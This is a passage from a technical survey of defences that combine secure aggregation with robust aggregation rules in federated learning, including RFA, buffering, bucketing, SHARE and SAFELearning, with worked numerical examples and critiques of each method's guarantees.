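Pillutla and colleagues had earlier found a way to approximate the geometric median with secure sums, and called the resulting training method RFA, for robust federated aggregation. The server broadcasts a current estimate $z_t$. Each client measures the distance from its update $x_i$ to this estimate and gives itself a weight that is smaller the farther away it is:

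$$\beta_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\max\{\nu,\ \lVert z_t - x_i\rVert\}}, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i \beta_{i,t}\,x_i}{\sum_i \beta_{i,t}}$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. Clients submit $\beta_{i,t}x_i$ and $\beta_{i,t}$ under masks, and the server divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second. The procedure is a smoothed version of an algorithm that Weiszfeld published in 1937. The geometric median is the point where the updates' pulls balance if each pulls with equal force, whatever its distance. Dividing by the distance makes the forces equal, but the distances are measured from the median, which is not yet known, so the calculation has to be repeated.

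If five clients hold the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and the estimate starts at their mean, 22, it moves to 8.3, then 4.2, then 3.8. The client with 100 has 20 percent of the weight in the mean, but only 5.9 percent in the first new average and 0.14 percent in the third. The true median is 3, so three steps remove most of the error but not all of it.

Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five averages suffice in practice, so a training round requires three to five times as much communication as plain averaging. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, even one weighted average improved robustness. With no corrupted clients, RFA was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the mean, which fits the general conflict between robustness and heterogeneous data. Letting each client keep part of the model to itself reduced the gap to 0.3 points. RFA's gains over plain averaging appeared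 with a linear model. When some clients trained neural networks on corrupted data, plain averaging did at least as well.

The same idea works for quantiles other than the median. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) uses repeated weighted means to find a quantile of the clients' errors, so clients don't have to send their individual errors to the server. It presents the method as a proof of concept and notes that much better methods may exist for single numbers.

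### Misreported weights

In RFA, each client computes its own weight. Velicheti and colleagues object that the method works only if Byzantine devices follow the protocol over several rounds, which they call a strong assumption in practice.

In the first step of the example, the four clients with small values have a combined weight of 0.206, and the client with 100 should report a weight of 0.013. If it reports 1 instead, the average becomes 83.4 rather than 8.3. It can also move the average anywhere, because it can submit any two numbers, not just ones based on its value of 100. Since the last average is the result, the client can follow the protocol until the last step and lie only then. A single client therefore has as much control over the result of RFA as over a plain mean.

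Limiting the weights helps little because an honest weight can be as large as $1/\nu$, which is a million for $\nu = 10^{-6}$. A larger $\nu$ lowers this maximum but also weakens the defence: once $\nu$ exceeds all the distances, every client has the same weight and the result is the mean. The protocol could instead make clients prove that they computed their weights correctly, but the proof would have to cover a division and the computation of a distance over the whole update. For this reason, Touat and colleagues consider RFA a poor fit for their committees.

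Counting under plain masks is just as fragile, as the answer of 1,000 showed. Its advantage is that a valid answer is easy to define. One multiplication can establish that a hidden number is 0 or 1, and a false answer that passes this check moves the count by only one.

### What the intermediate results reveal

The server learns more than the median from the seven counts. From 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 3, it can work out that two values are at most 2, one is above 2 and up to 3, one is above 3 and up to 4, none are above 4 and up to 64, and one is above 64. It does not learn which hospital holds which value. But if everyone knows that one hospital has unusual patients, the server may be able to link the value above 64 to that hospital.

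*Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) raises a more serious objection to median search by guessing, which is that each participant has to disclose how many of its own values lie below and above each guess. If a client has only one value, these counts can reveal it. The client with 3 would answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, which places its value between 2 and 3. The objection applies when participants report their counts openly. Secure aggregation hides the individual counts and reveals only the totals, which Giskard also blurs.

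RFA's averages can expose an individual more directly. Pillutla and colleagues call the procedure $s$-privacy preserving if no client ever has more than a share $s$ of the total weight, so that the server receives each update only as part of a mixture. The weighting formula does not guarantee a small $s$. In the example, the second estimate, 4.2, is close to the value of the client with 4, which then receives 78 percent of the weight in the next average. Updates with millions of coordinates will seldom be so close to the estimate, but when one is, the average barely hides it. A larger $\nu$ would protect it better but reduce robustness.

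## Averaging in buffers and buckets before a robust rule

Counting and reweighting take several successive secure sums for every step of the model. Dividing the clients into small sets, averaging the updates in each set once, and applying the robust rule to the averages has less overhead. Averaging is linear, so secure aggregation can compute the averages, and the robust rule does not need the individual updates.

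Suppose six clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100, and the last one is Byzantine. If the server pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 4, and 3 with 100, the averages are 3, 3 and 51.5, and their median is 3. The false update spoils only one average, which the median ignores. Statisticians use the same idea in the median-of-means estimator. But each Byzantine client can now also spoil an honest client's contribution. Two Byzantine clients in different pairs would contaminate two of the three averages and control the median, whereas the median of six separate updates can withstand two Byzantine clients.

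Researchers developed buffers so the server could train without waiting for slow clients, and buckets to help robust rules cope with heterogeneous data. Neither was meant to protect privacy, and in both designs the server receives every update in the clear.

### Buffers for clients that report at different times

In synchronous training, the server waits for all the chosen clients before each step, so the slowest client determines how long the step takes. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by taking a step whenever a single gradient arrives. But then the server has no other gradients to compare it with, and a Byzantine client that reports more often than the others gets more steps. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) addresses both problems by keeping $B$ buffers on the server.

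Their illustration has 15 clients, numbered from 0 to 14, and five buffers. The server puts the gradient from client $s$ into buffer $s \bmod 5$, so buffer 0 serves clients 0, 5 and 10, and buffer 3 serves clients 3, 8 and 13. Each buffer stores only a running average $h$. When the $N$-th gradient $g$ since the last step arrives, the server replaces the average with

$$h \leftarrow \frac{(N-1)\,h + g}{N}$$

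The server takes a step as soon as every buffer holds at least one gradient. With five buffers and gradients arriving from clients 3, 8, 0, 11, 2 and 4, in that order, the sixth gradient fills the last empty buffer. Buffer 3 holds the average of two gradients and the others hold one each. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the five averages, uses the result to take a gradient descent step, and empties all the buffers. Clients never wait, because the server answers each gradient at once with the latest model, whether or not it has just taken a step. A Byzantine client that sends a thousand gradients can dominate the average in its own buffer but cannot add to the other four.

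A buffer whose clients are all offline would stop the training. If no step has happened for a set time, the server therefore empties every buffer and evenly reassigns the clients that have recently responded among the buffers. It empties them first because a Byzantine client could otherwise leave a false gradient in its old buffer and then contaminate its new one as well.

The robust rule has to satisfy a condition that Yang and Li call $q$-Byzantine robustness. In every coordinate, the result must lie between the smallest and largest values of any $B-q$ buffers. If at most $q$ buffers are contaminated, this holds for the clean ones in particular, so the result stays within their range. The median satisfies the condition for $q = \lfloor (B-1)/2 \rfloor$, and a trimmed mean satisfies it if it drops $q$ values at each end. Since $r$ Byzantine clients can contaminate at most $r$ buffers, the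 design needs

$$r \le q < \frac{B}{2}$$

For the median, Yang and Li recommend using $B = 2r+1$ buffers to withstand $r$ Byzantine clients. With 15 clients, five buffers withstand two Byzantine clients, whichever buffers they are in, while a median of 15 separate gradients would withstand seven. Three Byzantine clients would do little harm if they all shared buffer 0, but clients 0, 1 and 2 would control the median because they are in three different buffers. The proof also counts clients with badly outdated gradients towards $r$.

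Using more buffers lets the method tolerate more attackers, but the buffers take longer to fill. With a single buffer and no robust rule, the method is ordinary asynchronous training. If each client has its own buffer, the server has to wait for every client before each step. Even without attackers, accuracy fell as the number of buffers grew.

Yang and Li tested the method with 30 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They used ten buffers against three Byzantine clients and 15 buffers against six. When the attackers added random noise to their gradients, or reversed them and multiplied them by ten, the buffered method clearly outperformed Kardam, an earlier asynchronous defence that discards suspicious gradients. Kardam's filters could not distinguish honest clients from Byzantine ones. In one setting with three attackers, they discarded 51.12 percent of the honest gradients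 and 51.08 percent of the Byzantine ones.

Attacks were harder to resist when the attackers knew the honest clients' gradients. To counter these attacks, Yang and Li had each client send its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which varies less than a single gradient. This version beat the alternatives under both of the informed attacks they tried, Fall of Empires and "A Little Is Enough", except when three clients used "A Little Is Enough", which did too little damage to show a difference between the methods. In a language-modelling test, the version without momentum, using the trimmed mean, did slightly worse than Kardam under these attacks.

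The buffers add little training time. A full run took between 1.6 and 10 percent longer than undefended asynchronous training, depending on the robust rule, while Kardam took about 30 percent longer. But Yang and Li divided the training data among the clients at random, so these experiments do not test how well the method works on heterogeneous data.

### Buckets for heterogeneous data

On heterogeneous data, a robust rule can ignore a large minority of honest clients. Suppose twelve of 22 clients send 1 and the other ten send −1. The mean is about 0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) use a similar example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* to explain why no single update can represent every client.

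Their remedy is to shuffle the $n$ updates at random in every round, split them into buckets of $s$, average each bucket, and pass the $\lceil n/s \rceil$ averages to the robust rule. In the example, buckets of 2 give eleven averages, each 1, 0 or −1. Their median is 0 unless all twelve clients with 1 are paired with one another, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles.

A lemma describes what bucketing gains and what it costs. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine share of the clients, and let $\rho^2$ be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. For the averages $y_i$ and $y_j$ of any two clean buckets,

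$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2 \le \frac{\rho^2}{s}$$

This is the usual effect of averaging $s$ independent values. The expected value of each clean average is the mean of all honest updates, since every honest client is equally likely to be in the bucket. But the contaminated share can rise from $\delta$ to $s\delta$, because each Byzantine client may land in a different bucket.

With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, the trade looks like this:

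| Bucket size | Number of buckets | Most buckets contaminated | Limit on squared distance | Shuffles without a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | $\rho^2$ | none |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | $\rho^2/2$ | none |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | $\rho^2/3$ | 36% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | $\rho^2/5$ | 95% |

With buckets of 2, at least eight of the 13 averages are always clean. With buckets of 3, the five Byzantine clients land in five different buckets in more than a third of rounds, leaving only four of the nine averages clean. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so attackers would soon get such a shuffle.

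The theoretically recommended bucket size is the largest safe one, $s = \lfloor \delta_{\max}/\delta \rfloor$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the contaminated share that the robust rule can withstand. This share is below one half for the two medians and below one quarter for Krum. With fewer attackers, the buckets can be larger and the method comes closer to a plain mean. The expected squared error is then at most of order $\delta\rho^2$ for Krum and the geometric median, so it goes to zero as $\delta$ does. (For the coordinate-wise median, the bound also grows with the number of coordinates.) Without bucketing, the error cannot be guaranteed to vanish this way. Allouah and colleagues proved that the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ of Krum and both medians is at least one third, even if only one client in a million is Byzantine.

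Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack, called mimic, that exploits heterogeneous data. All the Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client, so no filter can identify the false updates by their content. The attackers first observe the honest updates, find the direction in which those updates differ most, and choose a client whose updates lie far out in that direction. With five attackers among 25 clients, six of the updates reflect one client's data.

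To test this attack, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label and gave each honest client a consecutive portion, so a client typically saw only one or two different digits. The table gives the accuracy in percent with five attackers among 25 clients.

| Rule | Similar data | Heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, buckets of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
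| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far any update can move the result from that guess. It worked nearly as well without buckets, but someone has to choose the limit, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ. Bucketing helped the other robust rules considerably, although Krum remained poor. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, Krum's guarantee does not cover buckets of 2. The plain mean did best because attackers who copy an honest update barely move it, but it has no protection against cruder attacks.

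Bucketing also helped without any attackers. On data in which the most common digit appeared 500 times as often as the rarest, it raised accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 percent with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6 to 97.3 percent with the geometric median. The plain mean reached 98.7 percent. Without buckets, models trained with the medians in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

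Larger buckets made training converge faster in a test with 53 clients, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that buckets of 2 were usually enough. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, used the same size and showed that the guarantee needs a limit only on the average distance between honest updates, not on each pairwise distance.

Buckets and buffers differ mainly in how long an assignment lasts. The server reshuffles buckets every round, but it reassigns buffers only when one of them stays empty for too long. If clients 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0 and all have unusual data, that buffer's average will be unusual at every step, and a median may ignore those clients throughout training. Bucketing would soon mix them with other clients.

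### Unlucky shuffles and nearest-neighbour mixing

The reduction in variance holds only on average over all possible shuffles. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness greatly weakens the guarantee in the worst case. A shuffle may happen to put similar clients together. The bucket averages then differ as much as the separate updates did, but the contaminated share still rises, so bucketing is worse than doing nothing in that round. With five Byzantine clients among 25 and buckets of 2, for example, the share can rise from 20 percent to 38 percent. This uncertainty comes from the shuffle, so it remains even if every client computes its gradient exactly.

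In the example with 22 clients, the shuffle that defeats the median has a probability of about 0.07 percent, so it would occur around three times in 4,500 rounds. Three poor steps among thousands are unlikely to ruin a model when all clients are honest. They are more serious if an attacker can recognise those rounds and save its attack for them.

Allouah and colleagues propose a method without any randomness, nearest-neighbour mixing. It replaces every update $x_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

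$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. The server then applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates. Take the five updates −512, 1, 2, 4 and 5, with $f=1$. The four honest updates are one another's nearest neighbours, so each becomes their mean, 3. The update −512 is averaged with 1, 2 and 4 and becomes −126.25. The median of the mixed updates is 3, which equals the honest mean, while the median of the original five was 2.

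If the robust rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing gives a new coefficient

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

for every possible set of updates. The bound is most useful when attackers are rare. For a median with one Byzantine client among 100, Allouah and colleagues' own limit on the coefficient is about 4.1, and mixing lowers it to 0.41. With ten Byzantine clients, mixing raises the limit slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4.

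The gains in practice were larger than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on very heterogeneous MNIST data with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and five kinds of attack. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent under the attack that lowered it most.

| Rule | Alone | With buckets | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
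| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

For the geometric median, buckets made the worst case worse, but they did better than mixing when the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, reaching 91 percent compared with 86 percent. The setting was also hard for bucketing, since 17 clients in buckets of 2 give nine averages, of which four can be contaminated.

Nearest-neighbour mixing is worse for privacy than bucketing, however, because it needs the distance between every pair of individual updates. The server must either see the updates or compute those distances under encryption. The method also takes time proportional to $dn^2$. Buckets and buffers assign updates at random or by client number, so the server needs no information about an update before averaging it.

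### Secure sums inside buckets

An honest-but-curious server could copy each update before adding it to an average. Buckets and buffers therefore protect clients' privacy only if secure aggregation computes each average, so that the server receives a few sums instead of the individual updates.

Secure aggregation within buckets is straightforward in principle, since all clients take part in the same round. The clients in each bucket run the masking protocol among themselves, as in Velicheti and colleagues' SHARE system. Each client shares masks only with the others in its bucket, rather than with all $n-1$ other clients.

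The change does affect robustness. When updates arrive in the clear, the server can shuffle them after they arrive, so no attacker can know in advance who will share a bucket. With secure aggregation, masks cancel only within a bucket, so clients must learn their bucket before they send anything. In the example with buckets of 3, the five Byzantine clients could behave well until they were assigned to five different buckets, and attack only then. Waiting gives them no such opening if a majority of buckets is clean under every possible assignment.

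Very small buckets also give weak privacy. If 25 clients form pairs, one client is left over, and the sum for its bucket is just its own update. Adding that client to one of the pairs gives twelve buckets, at least seven of them clean, so the median remains safe. But in any pair, a client that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the sum to recover its partner's.

### Secure sums inside buffers

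Buffers are harder to protect because nobody knows in advance which clients' gradients will end up in the same buffer. The rule for when the server takes a step can also expose individual gradients. In the example with 15 clients, four of the five buffers held a single gradient when the server updated the model, so even a perfect secure sum would have revealed four clients' gradients. A private version would have to wait until each buffer held some minimum number of gradients from different clients.

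FedBuff, an asynchronous system that So and colleagues describe, uses "buffer" in a different sense. Its single buffer collects $K$ updates, and when it is full, the server takes a step using their plain average. There are no other averages to compare it with and no robust rule, so one Byzantine client can move the result anywhere. FedBuff protects privacy by keeping the buffer in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read. Such environments have little memory, which limits $K$.

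So and colleagues wanted to replace this hardware with masks, but ordinary pairwise masks do not cancel when updates come from different rounds. Suppose client 1 starts from the model of round 7 and client 2 from the model of round 9, and their shared mask is 40 in round 7 and 66 in round 9. Client 1 adds its mask to its update of 2 and sends 42. Client 2 subtracts its mask from its update of 3 and sends 3 − 66 = 37 (mod 100). The server's sum is 79 instead of 5. The clients can't agree to use the same round's mask, because neither knows when the other will finish. They also can't reuse the same mask in every round, because the server could subtract two messages from the same client and learn how its update had changed.

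In BASecAgg, So and colleagues' protocol, each client has its own mask, which doesn't have to cancel against the others. The server removes the masks by learning their sum. Each client splits its mask into pieces for the others to hold, much as SEPIA's participants split their numbers. With three clients holding pieces and arithmetic modulo 101, client 1 hides its mask of 40 in the line $40+3x$ and hands out 43, 46 and 49. Client 2 hides its mask of 66 in the line $66+5x$ and hands out 71, 76 and 81. The two clients send their masked updates, 2 + 40 = 42 and 3 + 66 = 69, whenever they are ready.

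Once the buffer is full, the server announces whose updates it contains and which rounds they come from. Each client adds the matching pieces and returns only the total, which is 13, 21 or 29. Any two of these totals determine the line $5+8x$, whose value at $x=0$ is 5, the sum of the masks modulo 101. The server subtracts 5 from 42 + 69 = 111 and gets 106, or 5 modulo 101, which is the sum of the updates. The masks can come from different rounds as long as each client adds the right pieces.

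The same property lets the server weight updates. The server usually gives old updates less influence, but multiplying messages by different weights would prevent pairwise masks from cancelling. In BASecAgg, clients multiply their pieces of the masks by the same weights the server uses before adding them, so the server recovers the weighted sum of the masks.

In general, any $U$ responses are enough to recover the sum, and up to $T$ colluding clients learn nothing, where $U$ must be larger than $T$. If $D$ of the $N$ clients may drop out, the protocol also needs $N - D \ge U$. Each piece is $1/(U-T)$ the length of an update. With 100 clients, $T=50$ and $U=70$, a client sends 99 pieces, each one twentieth the length of its update, for a total of about five times the update's size. It can send them before it finishes training.

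In tests with 100 clients, a buffer of ten updates and delays of up to ten rounds, BASecAgg was almost as accurate as FedBuff on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The only loss of accuracy comes from rounding the updates to whole numbers. However, So and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol, and BASecAgg, like FedBuff, produces one plain average.

Mask recovery does not require a single buffer, so a server could keep $2r+1$ buffers, recover a separate sum for each, and take the median of the averages. With at least ten updates in each buffer, the server would have to collect 110 updates per step to withstand five Byzantine clients, compared with ten for a single buffer.

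It would also have to deal with false pieces. In Yang and Li's design, a Byzantine client can contaminate only its own buffer, but in BASecAgg every client helps to recover the masks for every sum. If the client that should return 21 in the example returns 22, the server may draw the line through 13 and 22, get 4 for the sum of the masks, and arrive at 6 instead of 5. By doing the same for each buffer, one client could spoil all the averages. As in Giskard's committees, correcting such errors takes two extra responses for each false one. With 100 clients and $U=70$, the server could correct up to 15 false responses if nobody dropped out, but none if 30 clients did.

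## Secure sums within groups and a robust rule across them

The most direct answer to the conflict is to divide the clients into small groups, hide the updates inside each group with secure aggregation, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. If each group runs its own secure sum, instead of all clients helping to recover every sum, a client that returns a false share can spoil only its own group's average, which it could already do by sending a false update.

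Velicheti and colleagues' SHARE is the simplest version of this approach. In each round, the server randomly divides the $n$ clients into groups of $m$, collects one masked sum per group, and applies a robust rule to the $n/m$ group averages. It can repeat these steps within the round, using the same client updates but new random groups and new masks. After $R$ groupings, it averages the $R$ results and uses this average to change the model.

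SHARE works with any robust rule. If the server instead takes a plain mean of the group averages, the result is the same as federated averaging, however the clients are grouped. With one client per group, SHARE becomes an ordinary robust rule without privacy, and with all clients in a single group it becomes ordinary secure aggregation without robustness.

### How tolerance falls with group size

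Velicheti and colleagues proved that if a robust rule withstands $q_0$ Byzantine clients when it receives separate updates, SHARE with groups of $m$ withstands

$$q = \frac{q_0}{m}$$

As with buckets, in the worst case every Byzantine client contaminates a different group, and groups of $m$ clients produce only $1/m$ as many averages as there were updates. A median of 60 separate updates withstands 29 Byzantine clients. With groups of 3, the median is taken over 20 averages and withstands 9, and with groups of 6, it is taken over 10 averages and withstands 4. In general, the Byzantine share of the clients must be below $1/(2m)$, so hiding each update in a group of ten lowers the limit from 50 percent to 5 percent.

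Random grouping usually does better than the worst case, because some Byzantine clients land in the same group. If $q$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, the probability that a given group is clean is

$$\binom{n-q}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

With 12 Byzantine clients among 60 and groups of 3, this is $(48 \cdot 47 \cdot 46)/(60 \cdot 59 \cdot 58)$, or about 0.51.

| Group size | Number of groups | Chance that a group is clean | Average number of clean groups | Rounds with a clean majority |
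|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80% | 48 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 19.1 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 51% | 10.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 15 | 40% | 6.0 | 7% |
| 6 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.04% |

With groups of 2, the 12 Byzantine clients can contaminate at most 12 of the 30 groups, so the median is always safe. With groups of 3, they contaminate more than half of the 20 groups in 28 percent of rounds and exactly half, which is still enough to control the median, in another 38 percent. With groups of 6, uncontaminated groups are the majority in only about one of every 2,500 rounds.

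As with masked buckets, attackers learn their groups before they send anything, so they can behave honestly until they have a majority.

### The tests with 60 clients

Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, and similar data on every client. The malicious clients changed each of their training labels, numbered 0 to 9, to 9 minus its value. Without a defence, training diverged. With groups of 3, training converged with either Krum or the trimmed mean, but as the groups grew, accuracy fell and training began to diverge. A third rule, Zeno++, matched the accuracy of training without an attack at every group size they tried.

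They use their lemma to explain the trimmed mean's success. The rule removed two thirds of its inputs, so they set $q_0$ to 40, two thirds of 60, and concluded that groups of 3 withstand 40/3, or 13, malicious clients. But no rule can withstand 30 Byzantine clients out of 60, let alone 40. The trimmed mean removes one third of its inputs from each end. Attackers can all push in the same direction, so the rule is safe only if there are no more malicious inputs than it removes from one end. That limit is 20 of 60 separate updates, or six of 20 group averages. The guarantee therefore covers six malicious clients, but the test had 12, who would contaminate about ten groups on average.

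The result was probably good because the attack was weak. A client that trains on false labels still sends an update of roughly normal length, and if the other two clients in its group are honest, most of the group's average is honest too. Velicheti and colleagues also tried the stronger Fall of Empires attack, in which the malicious clients send the average of their updates with the sign reversed, in some tests multiplied by ten. But when they tested this attack against Krum and the trimmed mean, only three of the 60 clients were malicious. With groups of 3, these can contaminate at most three of the 20 averages, so the test is weak evidence about an attack by 12 clients.

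Zeno++ can do without a clean majority because the server has data of its own. It computes the gradient $\nabla f_s$ of the model's error on these data and gives each group's update $g$ the score

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla f_s, g \rangle - \rho\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ a small constant. The first term is high if the update would reduce the error on the server's data, and the second penalises long updates. The server discards every group whose score is below a threshold, even if only one group remains. With groups of 6, at least one of the ten groups is clean in 98.6 percent of rounds, although a clean majority hardly ever occurs.

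In these tests, the server held 5 percent of the training data, sampled from across the clients, with equal numbers of examples for each label. Hospitals or phone users who adopt federated learning to keep their data to themselves may not be able to provide such a sample.

### Honest updates lost with their groups

Grouping has a second drawback even when the robust rule works perfectly, because discarding a contaminated group also discards the honest updates in it. If 12 of 60 clients are malicious and each group has 3 clients, an honest client has a 37 percent chance of being grouped with at least one malicious one. On average, the server then loses about 18 of the 48 honest updates to exclude the 12 malicious ones. With groups of 6, it loses about 33.

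Regrouping is meant to recover this loss. An honest client whose group is contaminated in one grouping may be in a clean group in the next. With groups of 3, the probability that its group is contaminated in all of ten groupings is less than one in 20,000, and with groups of 6, it is about 2.6 percent. Velicheti and colleagues' convergence bound expresses the benefit as a variance. If the rule keeps $b$ groups and the honest updates have variance $\sigma_g^2$, the lost updates add an error of the order of

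$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{bm}\cdot\frac{n-q-bm}{R(n-q)-1}$$

For ten clean groups of 3 in the example, this is about $0.013\,\sigma_g^2$ with one grouping and a tenth of that with ten.

The benefit is greatest on heterogeneous data. When each client had images from only two of the ten classes, the median and Krum used alone failed even without an attack. Within SHARE, with groups of 3, both improved as the number of groupings increased. The improvement comes partly from reduced variance, which bucketing also provides.

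The bound has a separate term for the error of the robust rule, and regrouping does not reduce that term. With a median, regrouping can help the attackers, because SHARE takes a plain mean of the $R$ results and a single result that attackers control can move the model anywhere. With 12 malicious clients and groups of 3, the attackers contaminate more than half of the groups in at least one of ten groupings 96 percent of the time. Zeno++ avoids this problem because it does not depend on a majority. Velicheti and colleagues tested it against updates with reversed signs, scaled up 10 or 100 times. One grouping was enough for small groups with few attackers, and more groupings raised accuracy when there were more attackers or larger groups.

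Every client must send its whole masked update again for each grouping, so ten groupings multiply the main part of the traffic by ten. A client in a group of 3 exchanges keys with only 2 other clients per grouping instead of 59, but this saves little by comparison when updates have millions of entries. Regrouping also gives the server several different sums of the same updates, which weakens privacy.

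### A stricter filter across the groups

Wang, Pang and colleagues had independently proposed the same two-level structure in *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (2020), which Velicheti and colleagues learned of only after finishing their own work. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues chose one particular robust rule, FilterL2, which gives each group average a weight and repeatedly lowers the weights of suspicious averages. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the averages is contaminated and the clean ones have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, FilterL2's error is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, regardless of the number of model parameters.

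This guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 1/12. Since each malicious client may contaminate a different group, $q$ malicious clients require more than $12q$ groups. The share of malicious clients must therefore be below $1/(12m)$, one sixth of the limit for a median. If 1,000 clients form groups of ten, the guarantee covers up to eight malicious clients.

FilterL2's guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs all come from the same distribution, which is not true of individual clients with heterogeneous data. Wang and colleagues argue that grouping solves this problem, because the averages of large random groups approach the same normal distribution by the central limit theorem. Grouping would then both protect privacy and make the robust rule more reliable. But the argument holds only if the groups are much larger than the number of different kinds of client, and their main test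 on heterogeneous data used groups of four.

In that test, each of 100 clients held MNIST digits with three different labels, and ten of the clients were malicious. Under an attack designed to defeat Krum, FilterL2 reached 81.0 percent accuracy when applied to separate updates and 93.0 percent when applied to the averages of 25 groups. The success rate of one backdoor attack fell from 100 to 40 percent. The improvement is substantial, but FilterL2's guarantee would have required more than 120 groups. A median across the 25 groups would have been within its limit, since ten attackers can contaminate at most ten groups.

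The attack designed for Krum failed against every rule that Wang and colleagues tried on group averages, including Krum. The attacker had optimised its update to be the one Krum selects, but averaging with honest updates diluted it. They did not test an attack designed for groups, which might do better, or one designed for FilterL2. They also assume that the server and the clients never collude. In a group of four, three clients working with the server could recover the fourth client's update.

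### Groups that their members cannot see

If malicious clients know who is in which group, they can spread their attack evenly. If each group contained one attacker and they all added the same amount, no group would stand out. SAFELearning, the system by Zhang and colleagues, prevents this coordination by hiding group membership from the clients.

First, the protocol must prevent both the server and the clients from choosing the groups. Before anyone reveals anything, the server commits to a random number and the structure of the groups, and each client commits to its own random number. A hash function turns these numbers and the clients' public keys into identities, whose order determines the groups. Each client's final place depends on the identities of all the other clients, to stop it from searching for a favourable identity.

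Clients must agree on masks without learning who their partners are. In ordinary Diffie-Hellman key agreement, two colluding clients could tell that they were in the same group because they would receive the same honest clients' public keys. The server therefore changes the keys for each pair before passing them on.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23 and a private key $s$ gives the public key $5^s$. Two clients with the private keys 3 and 4 then have the public keys 10 and 4. The server picks the random exponent 2 for this pair and sends each client the square of the other's public key, so the first receives 16 and the second receives 8. The first computes $16^3$ and the second computes $8^4$, and both get 2, the seed for their mask. The server uses a different exponent for every pair, so no two clients receive recognisable copies of the same key.

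Each client shares masks only with a few neighbours in a ring. Two attackers who are neighbours can compare seeds and discover that they are in the same group, but other attackers in the same group can't tell that they share it.

### A tree of masks and a partial view of the sums

SHARE's server sees every group sum in full. SAFELearning hides the group sums with a second set of masks. The groups are the leaves of a tree, and clients in one group also share masks with clients in corresponding positions in other groups. These masks cancel only when the server adds the group sums further up the tree.

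Zhang and colleagues leave the high-order bits of the sums outside these additional masks so that the server can compare groups. Suppose two groups have sums of 37 and 210, and the mask between them can be at most 31. If the mask is 19, the server receives 37 + 19 = 56 and 210 − 19 = 191. It learns that the first sum is between 25 and 56 and the second is between 191 and 222, so it can tell that the second is much larger. Adding the two messages gives the exact total, 247.

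How many bits to reveal depends on the group size $n$. Zhang and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the probability that a client's update lies farther than $\epsilon$ from what the server sees. They show that the limit is the same, on average, for the partly hidden group sum as for the complete global model if the hidden range is

$$R_H = 2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\right)\epsilon$$

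They conclude that revealing the remaining bits leaks no more than the global model does. This does not follow, because two quantities with the same upper limit can still differ. For a group of 37, the hidden range is less than 3 percent of $\epsilon$, so the server can see the group's average quite accurately.

The server measures how far each group's visible bits are from the current model and computes the standard deviation of these distances. If the standard deviation exceeds a threshold, the server replaces the most distant group with the current model, which cancels that group's contribution, and repeats the test. The threshold is the average standard deviation over recent rounds, multiplied by a factor such as 1.2. If every group looks suspicious, the server may replace them all and lose that round's training.

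### Backdoor results and cost

Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients in 27 groups of about 37, training an image classifier on moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The attackers tried to plant backdoors, such as making the model classify green cars as birds, either in the last round before the model converged or over the last five. In most settings, the server detected every attack, removed nearly all the attackers and raised no false alarms. The backdoor did not get into the model, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

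The defence reached its limit when there were more attackers than groups, at which point the server replaced most groups in each round and training stalled. With 27 groups, attackers need to make up only about 3 percent of the clients to cause this. For comparison, a median across 27 groups is guaranteed to withstand 13 attackers, or 1.3 percent of the clients.

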